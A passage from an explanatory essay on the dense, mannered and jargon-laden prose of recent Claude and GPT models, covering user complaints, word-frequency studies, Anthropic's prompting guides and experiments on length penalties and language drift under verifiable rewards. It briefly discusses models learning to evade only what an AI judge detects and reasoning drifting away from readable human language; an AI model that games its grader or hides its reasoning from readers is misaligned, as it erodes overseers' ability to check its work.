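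This lends some support to Shevlin's doubts. Many ordinary readers may also like the rich vocabulary that an AI judge rewards, so a model tuned to score well with that judge would not necessarily displease them. But a preference for rich vocabulary does not imply a preference for metaphor, let alone nonsensical metaphor, because a story can use many different words and still describe everything literally.

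*What is Good?* (2026) found that simplifying a literary text's vocabulary lowered a language model's rating of it only slightly, while damaging its structure lowered the rating much more. The study had a DeepSeek model rate texts, including work by Virginia Woolf and George Orwell, before and after some of their qualities were removed. Removing all the literary features at once lowered the scores by 5.6 points. The model may have recognised some of the texts even in simpler words and scored them higher because of their reputation, which would make vocabulary look less important than it is.

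Both results could be right. This experiment removed ornament from accomplished writing, whereas Heilig added it to writing with no other merits. His texts were also only a few sentences long, so they had little structure to judge and word choice may have counted for more. If so, a model trained on an AI judge's scores for short samples could write with more flourishes than one trained on its scores for complete stories. Training one model on each kind of score and counting the metaphors in their writing would test this.

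People who ask GPT-5 for a story presumably want more than a bare report of events, and some may ask for a literary style, but they aren't asking for images that stop making sense when the reader thinks about them. At least one person, the forum user who complained, disliked such images, though the ratings by non-experts suggest that others might be more easily impressed.

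## Claude's invented terms in 2026, from "load-bearing" to Opus 5.5

In 2026, programmers who used Claude complained about technical explanations full of terms they could not understand. Readers who came across goblins in ChatGPT's answers at least knew the word. Anthropic received a bug report about one of Claude's terms, "load-bearing", in April, when Claude Opus 4.7 was new. Similar complaints followed about Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Opus 5.

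### What users reported

The table gives three phrases that users quoted in their complaints, with the probable meaning of each.

| Phrase | Probable meaning |
|---|---|
| "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link" | Limit the code that starts and ends each study, so that a frozen study can't stop a direct link from opening. |
| "direct model calls as replaceable semantic workers" | The program sends language tasks straight to a model, and another model could do the same job. |
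| "the Cause and the Lever Were Misstated" | The previous version of this report gave the wrong cause and recommended the wrong change. |

An experienced programmer could work out most of the sentence about studies. "Hung" and "wedge" are slang for frozen and stuck, and a deep link opens a particular page inside an app. But "study-lifecycle handlers" seems to be a name for parts of one project, and "cap" could mean a limit on how long they run or on how many there are. A worker is a process that carries out tasks for a larger program, but "semantic worker" isn't a standard kind of worker. The phrase about the lever comes from a heading in a revised report, and only someone who had read the earlier draft would know what that draft had misstated.

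Users disagreed about when the problem began. One remembered it starting suddenly with Fable 5. Another found Opus 4.8 natural to work with but constantly had to ask Opus 5 to rephrase its answers. Some switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and found its technical writing clearer, while others thought the newest models from both companies had the same fault.

These accounts show that the wording slowed some people down. They don't show how many, because programmers who understand Claude's explanations have little reason to join a discussion about them. Some users also guessed at the cause. One suggested that people may enjoy puzzling out what an AI means, or may like an AI that sounds clever. The second guess is the user-preference explanation in its simplest form, and nobody in these discussions had evidence for it. Others blamed training for long tasks that no person supervises.

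### "Load-bearing" and the limits of one user's count

A load-bearing wall holds up the structure above it. Writers have long used "load-bearing" for anything that other things depend on, such as an assumption in an argument, so models did not coin it. It is a stock word when a model overuses it, and it is often ornate.

The same is true of several other words in the complaints. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist who built a tool that translates Claudish into plainer English, says that expressions such as "gated on", which means dependent on, already exist in technical fields. He says Claude differs in how often it uses them, how it combines them and how tightly it compresses the result. "Seam", which some readers thought Claude had invented, has been a software term for about 20 years. It means a place where a programmer can change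 what a program does without editing the code there.

So the invented terms are often new combinations of existing words. One programmer complained of spending hours on text like "load-bearing pinned gate". A gate is a check that must succeed before work continues, and developers pin a component by fixing it to one version. Each word has a meaning, but the reader still has to guess what is pinned and what would break without the gate.

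*Claudialect* (Jadhav, 2026) cites the best-known count. One user found 0.5 uses of "load-bearing" per 10,000 words in text by Opus 4.6 and 12.0 in text by Opus 4.7, a 24-fold increase.

The ratio could easily change because the earlier figure is small. A single use in 20,000 words would produce a rate of 0.5, and a second use would have halved the ratio to 12. The user may also have given the two models different work. Claude Code reads the files in a project, so if the model had written "load-bearing" in its notes, it would read the word again in later sessions and might repeat it.

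Jadhav calls one person's count "a thin basis for a factor of 24" but thinks the complaints are consistent enough to show beyond doubt that use of the word increased. An increase seems likely, but the complaints aren't independent of one another. A discussion of how to stop Claude using the word drew 229 comments, and at least five websites published instructions. Anyone who had read these would then be more likely to notice the word.

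The timing fits Jackson Kernion's account of how Claude's training changed after Opus 4.6. But Anthropic will have changed other things between the two releases, and the count can't separate their effects.

Many users tried to ban the word in CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that Claude Code reads, and reported that the model used it anyway. One disadvantage of a ban is that it puts the word in front of the model at the start of every session. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that, for changing the style of progress updates, examples of good updates tend to work better than prohibitions.

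The same users don't seem to object to words just because they are strange. While Claude Code works, it displays a random verb, such as "Flibbertigibbeting", from a list of about 185 written by Anthropic's staff. Fans have compiled a dictionary of these verbs, with phonetic transcriptions. Jadhav thinks users tolerate them because a setting can replace them, whereas only a new model can remove a trained habit. A simpler reason is that nobody has to understand "Flibbertigibbeting" to find out what the program did to their code, while a programmer who misreads "load-bearing pinned gate" may approve the wrong change.

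### Half the pull requests in one vocabulary group

Louis Abraham looked for the style on a much larger scale, in more than 460,000 pull requests on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. A pull request is a proposal to change a program. Its author describes the change so that others can decide whether to accept it.

Abraham used a program to sort the descriptions into eight groups by their vocabulary, rather than searching for particular words. Every description had to go into one of the groups. Gruber (2026) quotes the result that one group grew from 1.0% of the descriptions at the start of 2025 to 45% by the middle of 2026.

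Gruber presents this as evidence that Claude is repetitive. It is good evidence that programmers now describe their changes in more uniform language, and a change that large in 18 months is hard to explain without chatbots. Attributing it to Claude would take more evidence, because nobody knows who or what wrote most of the descriptions. Some programmers in the group may have used other models, which share many of Claude's phrases, and others may have written the descriptions themselves, using vocabulary they picked up from what they read all day.

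The sorting also exaggerates how alike the descriptions are. The program has only eight groups to choose from, so it must put descriptions that only faintly resemble a group's style together with those written entirely in that style. So the 45% is not an estimate of the share that Claude wrote.

Even if Claude had written every description in the group, the growth wouldn't show that its style had changed, because the group would also grow if more programmers let Claude write their descriptions. To separate adoption from style, a researcher would need descriptions known to come from particular models. By default, Claude Code adds the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude" to the record of a code change. Users can turn this off, so a missing line doesn't show that Claude wasn't used. Still, comparing labelled changes from before and after the release of Opus 4.7 would be a much better test of "load-bearing"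 than one user's count.

It still wouldn't measure invented terms, which are too rare for word-counting methods to detect. To count them, someone would have to collect successive models' explanations of the same problems, mark every technical-looking term that the text doesn't define, and check whether programmers use it elsewhere.

### Can coin a word, or will coin one?

Newer models may invent more terms only because they have become better at it. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) offers a way to examine this, although it covers Korean slang and new expressions rather than technical English. The researchers collected 4,271 recent Korean words and tested 21 models on them, and two of the tests involve making words.

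One test measures a model's ability to form new words. The researchers gave a model the parts of a real new word and asked it to combine them. For example, Korean speakers formed a word for a sudden awkward silence by taking one syllable from each of three words. The model scored a point if it produced the word people actually use.

The other test comes closer to measuring whether models are inclined to coin words. For each word, the researchers described the real online community that had coined it and the idea it named, but left out the word itself. Four copies of the same model then wrote to one another over twelve episodes, without being told to invent anything. Afterwards, the researchers asked each copy separately whether a name had emerged, and a model from another company checked whether at least two copies gave the same one. Both tests used only words that the model had failed to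 define when it saw them alone, so the model was less likely to be remembering them.

| Model | Assembled the real word from its parts | Copies settled on a shared name |
|---|---|---|
| EXAONE 3.5 (7.8 billion parameters) | 7.3% | 60.0% |
| EXAONE 4.0 (32 billion parameters) | 13.5% | 4.0% |
| HyperCLOVA X 007 | 22.4% | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o | 29.0% | 20.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.4% | 95.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.3% | 95.8% |
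| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.1% | 100.0% |

The strongest models do well on both tests, but being able to build a word evidently doesn't mean that a model will make one unasked. GPT-4o was better than HyperCLOVA X at building words but settled on a name less than a third as often. EXAONE 4.0 built the right word nearly twice as often as the smaller EXAONE 3.5, yet its copies almost never settled on a name.

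The second test has several weaknesses as a measure of how inclined models are to invent terms. The percentages imply only about 19 to 25 situations per model. Four copies that each invented a different name would count as having formed none, so the score reflects agreement as well as invention. Asking whether a name emerged may also prompt a copy to supply one. The researchers also chose situations in which people had needed a new word, so coining one was sensible. In 42.9% of the situations, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced the word that the real community had coined.

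Claude doesn't stand out in these results. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash settled on a name in every situation, slightly more often than the two Claude models. The study did not include Opus or Fable, the models that programmers complained about. But if GPT-5.6 does explain code in more ordinary terms than Opus 5, as some users say, it's probably not because GPT-5.6 is generally unable or reluctant to coin names.

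A model that works on a program for hours has to refer repeatedly to things that have no name, much as the copies in the experiment did. The difference may be whether it keeps its working labels out of what it writes for users.

### What Anthropic tells developers

In its guide to Fable 5, Anthropic recommends different writing rules for the model's working notes and its final message. The suggested instruction allows "terse shorthand" between tool calls, the steps where the model runs a search or a program. For the final summary, it requires complete sentences instead of chains of arrows, and a plain explanation of each file or setting. The instruction ends, "If you have to choose between short and clear, choose clear."

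The guide also warns against a common way of shortening text, which is to squeeze every detail into fragments and jargon. The model should instead leave out details that wouldn't affect what the reader does next. Users who respond to a long, confusing answer by asking for a brief one may get the same content in fewer words, and find it harder to read, unless they also ask for clarity.

Anthropic's guide to Opus 5 treats length as the main problem. The model's answers run longer than those of earlier Opus models, and it announces more of what it is about to do. The guide offers an instruction to keep responses "focused, brief, and concise" but doesn't mention metaphors or undefined terms, even though some of the angriest complaints concerned Opus 5. Anthropic may not have noticed the problem, or may have considered length more important to developers.

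Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* covers the density of that model's prose and addresses metaphor separately. DAIR.AI Academy reprints the suggested instruction on metaphor in its tutorial *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1*. The instruction's examples of phrases to avoid include "dial worth turning" and "this point earns its keep", used in place of "this point still matters". According to the instruction, such phrases exist "to display the writer" and irritate readers by making them work harder. The tutorial applies the rule to a message about a budgeting app, changing "Automatic imports give your budget a clearer runway" to "Automatic imports can save you time."

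Anthropic tells developers that metaphors annoy readers, which it would probably not do if it had tested metaphors on its users and found that they liked them. But it cites no reader data for the claim, and a company can dislike a habit that its own preference tuning produced.

The instruction to use a literal phrase whenever one is available wouldn't remove every invented term either. It covers "honesty gate" but not "requirement-to-check-to-decision loop", the phrase from the power electronics paper, which is clumsy and undefined but contains little metaphor. The Fable 5 instruction against earlier labels and stacked compounds is better suited to that phrase.

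Anthropic also uses system prompts to discourage particular words. In *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, Breunig (2026) compared the instructions for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's chat app. In the newer version, Anthropic tells Claude to avoid "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", because words like these "come off as disingenuous". Breunig infers that Anthropic either found the habit hard to remove by training or noticed it too late to try. Anthropic had also added and removed instructions against such words between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, which suggests that a habit can return after the company thinks it has fixed it.

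Breunig worked from a leaked copy of the prompt, but others can check it against the versions that Anthropic publishes.

The comparison also suggests a cause for some of the dense syntax. Fable 5's prompt told the model to avoid bullet points in explanations and reports, and Breunig thinks Fable 5 and Opus 5 responded by packing the same curt points into paragraphs. Fragments are harder to follow in a paragraph than in a list, where each has its own line, because the paragraph lacks connecting words. Fable 5.1's prompt relaxes the rule and limits the strictest version to friendly or emotional conversations.

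That explanation is plausible for the chat app, but it can't explain the whole problem. Claude Code has a different system prompt, and its users complained too. Anthropic's guides also describe dense writing in products where outside developers write the system prompt. Some of those developers may have added a similar rule, since Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* includes one for people who want fewer bullet points. The same page now warns that on Fable 5.1 such a rule can remove structure the content needs.

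These guides describe what developers will see and suggest text that may correct it, but none of them names a cause in training. cmart says that Anthropic's own public writing, including its research reports and the document that sets out Claude's intended character, has none of Claude's mannerisms. This is one reader's impression, but like the guides, it suggests that the people who write for Anthropic don't regard the style as a model of good prose.

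### Does Opus 5.5 write more plainly?

According to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, the model's reports on long tasks "say plainly what it did", what it found and what it needs from the user, and the model explains code changes in plain language. Anthropic gives no figures for either claim.

The best public figures come from Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026). Graphite is a marketing agency that advises companies on how to appear in search results, so it has a commercial interest in AI-written articles. Anyone can download the study's articles and results to check them. Graphite gave all the models the same prompt, which did not ask them to imitate a person or avoid familiar signs of AI. The human articles date from before ChatGPT.

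Franzen reports most of the underlying numbers.

| Measure | People | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference from human word use | 0 | 0.064 | 0.052 | 0.109 |
| Mannered-prose score, from 0 to 100 | 6.65 | 16.75 | 10.57 | 7.91 |

The difference in word use compares how often each word appears in each collection, and lower values mean closer agreement. Opus 5.5's is 19% lower than Opus 5's. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model at the time, was twice as far from the human articles as Opus 5.5 and slightly further than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at 0.101. But Astra's prose was less ornate than Claude's. A model can therefore choose unusual words without using many metaphors, so the measure of word use alone is not a reliable guide to how plainly a model explains things.

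The mannered-prose score fell by 37% from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5's score is still about 1.6 times that of the human articles, but the gap shrank by more than 60%, from 10.1 points to 3.9.

The scores have an obvious weakness because a Claude model assigned them. Graphite had Opus 5 read articles on 1,000 of the 9,974 topics and judge how mannered they were. Opus 5 rated its own articles as more mannered than those by Opus 5.5, Astra or people, so it did not favour its own writing. But it may still miss metaphors that it treats as ordinary English. If Anthropic used a similar judge while training Opus 5.5, the new model may have learned to avoid only the flourishes that a Claude model recognises. Asking people to score a few hundred of the same articles would settle both doubts.

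Em-dash use changed the most. It fell 99% from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, from 2.92 per 1,000 words to 0.015, or about one in 67,000 words. Astra used 95% fewer than GPT-5. Both new models use em-dashes much less than the human writers did, so a text with several of them is, if anything, less likely to be in either model's default style.

Graphite's chief AI officer, Gregory Druck, suspects that developers test for well-known signs of AI writing and train against them. The em-dash, a well-known sign, almost disappeared, while the total number of overused words, phrases and sentence patterns fell only 4%, from 2,666 to 2,548. This is what one would expect if he is right, but Graphite has no evidence about how the companies trained their models.

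Some of the remaining expressions are very common in Opus 5.5's articles. It wrote "this matters" 116 times as often as the human authors and "adds another layer" 27 times as often. It also used "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5 did, but rarely used "is genuinely", which Opus 5 favoured. If public complaints did cause the changes, users have had some influence over Claude's style by getting features removed, which is different from having chosen the style in the first place.

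Such counts track the complaints about technical explanations poorly. Franzen reports 3,746 overused expressions for Opus 4, 3,059 for Opus 4.6 and 2,666 for Opus 5. The count fell by 13% between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5, the same period in which programmers began to complain that they couldn't understand Claude.

The most likely reason is that Graphite measured something else. Its models wrote general articles, not summaries of a long programming task, so they had little occasion to develop their own terms. Its counts also leave out rare expressions. The searchable results include only words and phrases that appear in at least 250 articles by one model or by people. The study therefore gives good evidence that Opus 5.5 uses fewer em-dashes and some evidence that it uses fewer metaphors, but none about invented terms. It also doesn't measure syntax, which Clark and colleagues compared in Opus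 5 and Opus 5.5.

Graphite published its results before the release of Claude Fable 5.2, so they don't cover that model. Anthropic still gives advice on the subject, and *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* includes a section on making reports easy to follow, for developers whose users read them after long tasks. Developers can't fix the problem by changing how long the model thinks, because that setting barely affects the length of its replies. Anthropic tells them to change length and tone through the prompt, so each developer decides whether to ask for plainer writing.

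## Training for short correct answers: the 2026 study of hard-to-read AI text

Graphite's counts cover words and phrases, so they can't show whether the sentences became harder to follow. Clark and colleagues studied the sentences in October 2026 and proposed a cause that doesn't involve users' tastes. People who write unclearly tend to find out when someone misunderstands them. A model rewarded for working code or a correct number gets no such correction. If its training also penalises long answers, it should learn to favour wording that packs more into fewer tokens, whether or not a person can follow it.

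The researchers call this a pressure for information density. They tested whether recent models overuse wording known to slow readers down, and whether penalising length during training can push a model towards such wording.

### Six kinds of difficult wording

Earlier laboratory studies had linked the features in the table to slow reading or confusion. The examples come from the models' answers.

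| Feature | Example | Possible difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word pair | "Every behavioral test was verified red against the original" | Readers predict words as they go, and an unfamiliar combination is hard to predict. |
| Long dependency | "A cat who can always get up and away is a much calmer cat" | The reader has to remember "a cat" until its verb arrives eight words later. |
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | No word marks the start of the clause. |
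| Stacked nouns (three or more) | "a horror movie soundtrack generator" | The reader has to work out which nouns belong together. |
| Noun used as a verb | "cushions price spikes" | The verb can look like a noun at first. |
| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "A song doesn't ask you to turn melancholy into a calendar item" | The sentence can't be literally true, so the reader has to find another meaning. |

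The sentence about tests seems to mean that each new test failed on the old code. Programmers call a failing test "red", so a specialist might understand it at once.

Two of the measures, rare word pairs and noun stacks, can detect invented terms. "Lie window" would probably count as a rare pair, and a compound of three nouns would count as a stack. The researchers' parody of the style includes "reader-patience budget", which counts as both. But the program doesn't check whether the text defines a term or whether specialists use it. It counts a word pair as rare if the pair never occurs in a reference collection, which for chat consists of film and television subtitles. An established technical term could easily be missing from those subtitles. The program would also treat "boundary" as an ordinary word even if the text gave it a private meaning.

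The count of nouns used as verbs has a similar problem because it includes both real inventions, such as "calendar it", and verbs that have been in dictionaries for centuries, such as "cushion".

### Fourteen models and three kinds of writing

Nine of the 14 models were large and recent: Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models: the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1, and three models from the Olmo 3 family (a base model, a chat model called Instruct, and Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers).

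For the chat setting, 12 of the models each held ten conversations on everyday subjects, such as learning the guitar at 40 or getting a first dog, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 playing the human. For coding, the nine large models each searched five real programs for bugs and fixed any they found, while Sonnet 4.6 played the programs' owner and asked about the changes. The researchers analysed only the final message of each turn, not what the model wrote between steps. For the third setting, all 14 models wrote ten essays on each of seven school assignments.

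The chat models ran in the same open-source program, not in their makers' products, and received nearly identical instructions. Any dense wording in these texts therefore can't come from the system prompt of Anthropic's chat app, whose rule against bullet points was one suspected cause.

The human texts were film subtitles for comparison with chat, posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange for comparison with coding, and 2,934 high-scoring essays by American school students. Film dialogue is a poor match for advice on whether to rent or buy a home. The researchers didn't count nouns used as verbs or inanimate subjects in the subtitles and posts, and they used both collections to decide which word pairs were rare. The comparison with people on these three features therefore depends on the student essays.

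For a closer comparison, the team used a program to translate each of the models' sentences into Japanese and back into English. This should mostly preserve the meaning but change the wording. If a construction becomes less common after translation, the model could have expressed much the same thing without it.

### What the models overused

In all three settings, almost all the large models used rare word pairs more often than the paraphrases of their text did. The same was largely true of nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects, and object relative clauses without "that". Clauses that kept "that" were less common in the models' text than in the paraphrases, so the models seem to omit the word more often rather than use more relative clauses in general. In chat and coding, the models also tended to stack more nouns and put grammatically linked words farther apart.

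All nine large models used more rare pairs and inanimate subjects than people did. Most also used longer dependencies, more stacked nouns and, in conversation, more object relative clauses without "that".

The habit of dropping "that" may be fairly new. In the comparison by Reinhart and his colleagues, GPT-4o wrote sentences such as "I think he went", without "that", less often than people did. Recent training methods could explain a change between 2024 and 2026, but companies changed many other things in those years.

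The differences were smaller in the essays. Stacked nouns changed significantly after translation for only two models, and dependencies stayed the same length or became slightly longer. Clark and colleagues suggest that long exchanges put more pressure on a model to compress. That would fit Anthropic's warning that Claude builds up a private vocabulary during long tasks. But school essays also have a familiar form, with many published examples, and that alone could keep a model's wording conventional. Comparing the first and last replies of each conversation would help separate the two explanations.

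Translation programs favour common wording, so translating a text into another language and back would probably make almost any text plainer, including a good novelist's. The researchers don't report doing this with the human texts, which would have shown how large the effect is. The small models provide a partial check. The word pairs in text from the two Llama models and the Olmo base model changed little, so translation doesn't reduce rare pairs by the same amount in every text.

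The result for "that" is less reliable. Japanese has no equivalent of the optional word, so the translated sentence doesn't show whether the English original contained it. When translating back into English, the program adds or omits "that" according to its own tendencies. The team repeated the procedure with Russian and with a second translation program, but reports only the length of those paraphrases.

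The clearest sign of improvement is in Claude. Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons across seven measures and three settings, and in eight of them the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. The comparisons aren't independent, because several measures are based on the same sentences, and each model completed only five coding sessions. But the overall difference was in the same direction in all three kinds of writing, which is good evidence that Opus 5.5 uses fewer of these constructions.

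*AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) takes the improvement as a sign that readability is a choice developers make in training. The result shows that newer models don't have to write more densely, but it doesn't show what Anthropic changed. The company may have rewarded clear explanations, reduced a length penalty or trained on plainer example answers.

### Do the Olmo models show the effect of training?

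The three Olmo models share a base model, so comparing them should give a better clue about the effects of training than comparing models from different companies. The differences between a model's text and its paraphrases were smallest for the base model, larger for Instruct, and largest for Think, whose results were as extreme as those of the large models. Think is built for reasoning, so this seems to support the researchers' hypothesis.

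However, the three models are not successive stages of one process. According to *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute trained Think on example answers, then with preference tuning, then with verifiable rewards. Instruct started from the version of Think that had learned only from example answers, and then went through all three kinds of training itself. Because both models were trained with verifiable rewards, comparing them can't show what those rewards did.

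Instruct's language was less dense than Think's, which also fits poorly with the idea that pressure to be brief made Olmo's language dense. The Allen Institute designed Instruct for short, direct answers. Because judges tend to prefer longer answers, the institute filtered Instruct's preference data to keep the two chat answers in each pair within 100 tokens of each other. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, though, because removing a preference for length is milder than penalising length.

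Distillation could explain the pattern instead. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), Think's example answers included about 2.3 million written by two other reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Think may have copied their style. Instruct then trained on about 2.2 million more examples, which had the reasoning removed and included some answers from OpenAI's GPT models. This could have weakened any style it had picked up. DeepSeek-R1 had itself trained with rewards for correct answers, so such rewards might still be the original source of the style.

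The test also had a fault because the software discarded the system prompt intended for Think, so Think ran with a different one from the other models.

The Allen Institute has published what researchers would need for a better comparison. They could measure Think's writing just before and after its training with verifiable rewards. They could also test Olmo 3 RL-Zero, which went straight from the base model to verifiable rewards, without example answers or preference tuning. If RL-Zero's explanations were dense, copying from other chat models during those stages could not be the reason.

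### A penalty for every token

Clark and colleagues could not observe a commercial model during training, so they tested the mechanism on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open chat model. The model had to turn a record of an event into one English sentence. In one record, the event is "mail", the person acting is "he", the object is "a book" and the recipient is "the kids". Both "He mailed the kids a book" and "He mailed a book to the kids" are correct.

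A program checked that each sentence contained every phrase from the record, word for word and in the right grammatical role. It also checked the format, such as the capital letter and full stop. The score was:

> score = (1 if the sentence passes, 0 if it fails) − λ × number of tokens

The researchers set the length penalty λ (lambda) to 0, 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1 per token. Suppose the record shows that a woman knew the answer was wrong. The table gives scores for three possible sentences, counting each word and the full stop as one token each.

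| Sentence | Tokens | Passes? | Score with λ = 0 | Score with λ = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She knew the answer was wrong. | 7 | Yes | 1 | 0.79 |
| She knew that the answer was wrong. | 8 | Yes | 1 | 0.76 |
| The answer was wrong. | 5 | No | 0 | −0.15 |

The model wrote 16 sentences for each record, and training compared each score with the average of the 16. If half the sentences contained "that", the average with λ at 0.03 would be 0.775. Sentences without "that" would score 0.015 above the average and those with it 0.015 below, so training would make the shorter version slightly more probable. The penalty always favors shorter sentences, and the model wrote 64,000 sentences in each run, so a tiny difference can add up to a firm habit. Leaving out information doesn't improve the score, because a failed sentence loses a whole point.

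The training records covered four choices of wording. In three, one version was a token shorter: "gave his wife a gift" or "gave a gift to his wife", "the book the professor wrote" with or without "that", and "knew the answer was wrong" with or without "that". In the fourth, "picked up the book" or "picked the book up", the two versions were the same length.

Some runs had no KL penalty, the deduction that keeps a model close to its starting point. In those runs, every length penalty above zero led the model to omit "that" more than 98% of the time in both constructions where it is optional. People, by contrast, vary with context and are more likely to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict.

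Without a length penalty or a KL penalty, the share of short versions ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random starting conditions. A reward for correctness alone therefore didn't favour short wording.

With the KL penalty in place, the preference for short versions grew more gradually. The researchers derive the expected change from the same solution that shows how preference tuning amplifies a taste:

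> new odds of the short version = old odds × exp(λ × tokens saved / β)

They set β, the strength of the KL penalty, to 0.04. If the model started out equally likely to choose either version and the short one was one token shorter, the formula predicts that it would end up choosing the short version 56% of the time with λ at 0.01, 68% at 0.03 and 92% at 0.1.

The habit spread to some constructions outside the training records. The model also dropped "that" after "sure" and "so", as in "spoke slowly so we could follow along". Only one of four less similar choices changed, and only without the KL penalty, when the model came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house". It didn't become more likely to shorten "in order to catch the train" or to replace a passive sentence with a shorter active one, although either change would usually have saved two tokens. It already preferred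 "all the cookies" to "all of the cookies" before training, so training had little room to change that choice.

The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar even when no one asks it to write tersely. The limited transfer suggests the model mostly learned a few ways to save tokens, such as dropping "that", rather than a general rule to be brief. A larger model trained on more varied tasks might generalise further.

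### From a missing "that" to an invented term

Dropping "that" is very different from inventing a term like "honesty gate", because the model was choosing between two existing constructions that mean the same thing. Most readers would hardly notice the difference. The checking program also required the exact phrases from the record, so the model would have failed if it had replaced them with its own terms.

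Under the formula, a length penalty could favor invented terms far more strongly. Suppose a two-token label replaces a twelve-token description and still passes the check. With λ at 0.03 and β at 0.04, saving ten tokens would multiply the odds of the label by exp(7.5), or about 1,800. Leaving the label undefined would save more tokens. The researchers didn't test this extrapolation.

This is hard to apply to programming. In the experiment, the model had to include every phrase, so it couldn't save tokens by saying nothing. But if an automatic test scores only the code, the model saves the most tokens by leaving out the explanation. For a length penalty to produce dense explanations of code, some other part of the training would have to reward their content.

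Jackson Kernion's account of Claude's training suggests one possibility. If training rewards explanations that another model can understand and penalises length, an explanation that uses an undefined label could score well as long as the other model can work out what the label means. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company combined that reward with a length penalty.

Moonshot also used a length penalty for Kimi K1.5, an earlier relative of the Kimi model in the 2026 study, according to Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*. Li and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese company Xiaomi, applied their own length penalty to much larger models than the one that learned to drop "that". They penalised a long answer only if the model had solved the problem in every attempt.

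During this training, a 30-billion-parameter model began to write in what the researchers call a "telegraphic" style, with fragments such as "cosine even, sine odd". It also used fewer linking words such as "but". In a related experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, training only on mathematics shortened answers to general-knowledge questions by 33% and to programming problems by 32%. Training in one subject can therefore affect a model's answers in others, though shorter answers aren't necessarily denser.

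When the researchers removed the length penalty and rewarded only correct answers, most of the telegraphic style disappeared. This supports Clark and colleagues on the effect of penalising length, but counts against the idea that verifiable rewards alone produce dense language. The observation comes from reading samples, mainly of the model's reasoning, so it doesn't show how the final explanations changed.

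Saving tokens also can't explain everything about the style. Anthropic's example of mannered prose, "this point earns its keep", is longer than "this point still matters". A tool that translates Claudish turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land" into "Only owners can merge", which is shorter and has no invented term.

### Language drift without a length penalty

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, explain language drift, or movement away from human usage, without relying on a length penalty. Training on example answers limits drift because it keeps pulling the model towards a fixed set of texts. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a reward for the final answer doesn't limit drift in the reasoning before it. Sullivan and Koller prove that a model's reasoning could move any distance from human language without lowering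 its reward.

The proof shows only that drift is possible. The researchers expect it mainly when a model has to learn something new, because a model that can already solve a problem only needs to repeat what works.

Researchers in the 2026 study trained three small base models on school mathematics problems, either by having them imitate written solutions or by rewarding correct answers. Other models then read the beginning of each solution, without the question, and guessed the final answer. Llama's and Gemma's solutions were harder to follow after training with rewards than after imitation. Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems, showed almost no difference.

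One problem involves a $100 visit to a dog groomer. After training with rewards, Llama wrote that "the cost of the dog is $100" and then reached the correct discounted price. This resembles inventing a term by giving an ordinary phrase a private meaning, but the solution was longer than the one from the imitation-trained Llama, so the phrase did not save words overall. It may also have been a simple mistake, since the reward-trained Llama models solved only 23% of the problems.

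The test measures whether small language models can follow a solution, not whether people can. It also concerns reasoning, which users may never see. Words with private meanings affect users only if the model also uses them in its final message, as Anthropic says Claude sometimes does after long tasks.

Sullivan and Koller also review earlier cases of drift. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with verifiable rewards, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. A penalty for mixing languages made the text more readable but lowered the model's performance. In a 2020 study, language models played games where they had to describe things to each other, and the meanings of some words shifted. This case is closer to Kernion's account because the models were learning to communicate with other models.

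The researchers also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach. This theorem doesn't show that developers have to accept obscure explanations to get accurate answers, because the definition of drift covers answers as well as reasoning. A model that became completely certain of every answer would count as having drifted infinitely far, even if it explained each one in ordinary English.

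### Do readers find the dense text harder?

Clark and colleagues did not ask anyone to read the models' text. A construction that slowed readers in an earlier experiment can be easy to read in another sentence. One of the team's examples of a missing "that", "activities they care about", is ordinary English. Difficulty also depends on how many of these features occur together, but the study counts each one separately.

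The closest evidence from real users comes from *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, by Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026). They examined more than 84,000 ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about money or health, held between July and October 2025. As signs of trouble, they looked for users repeating a request and users saying they hadn't understood the answer.

They measured density by dividing the number of nouns, verbs and adjectives by the number of other words, so dropping "that" or stacking nouns would raise it. On its own, density had no significant connection with either sign of trouble. In conversations about money, however, users were more likely to ask for clarification after longer answers when the answers were dense, and less likely to ask after longer answers when they were less dense. This pattern didn't appear in the conversations about health.

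This gives some support to the idea that long, dense answers cause problems, but complicated questions could instead cause both the dense answers and the confusion. Some confused users also give up without asking anything. The conversations took place before programmers began complaining about Claude in 2026, and none of them include Claude.

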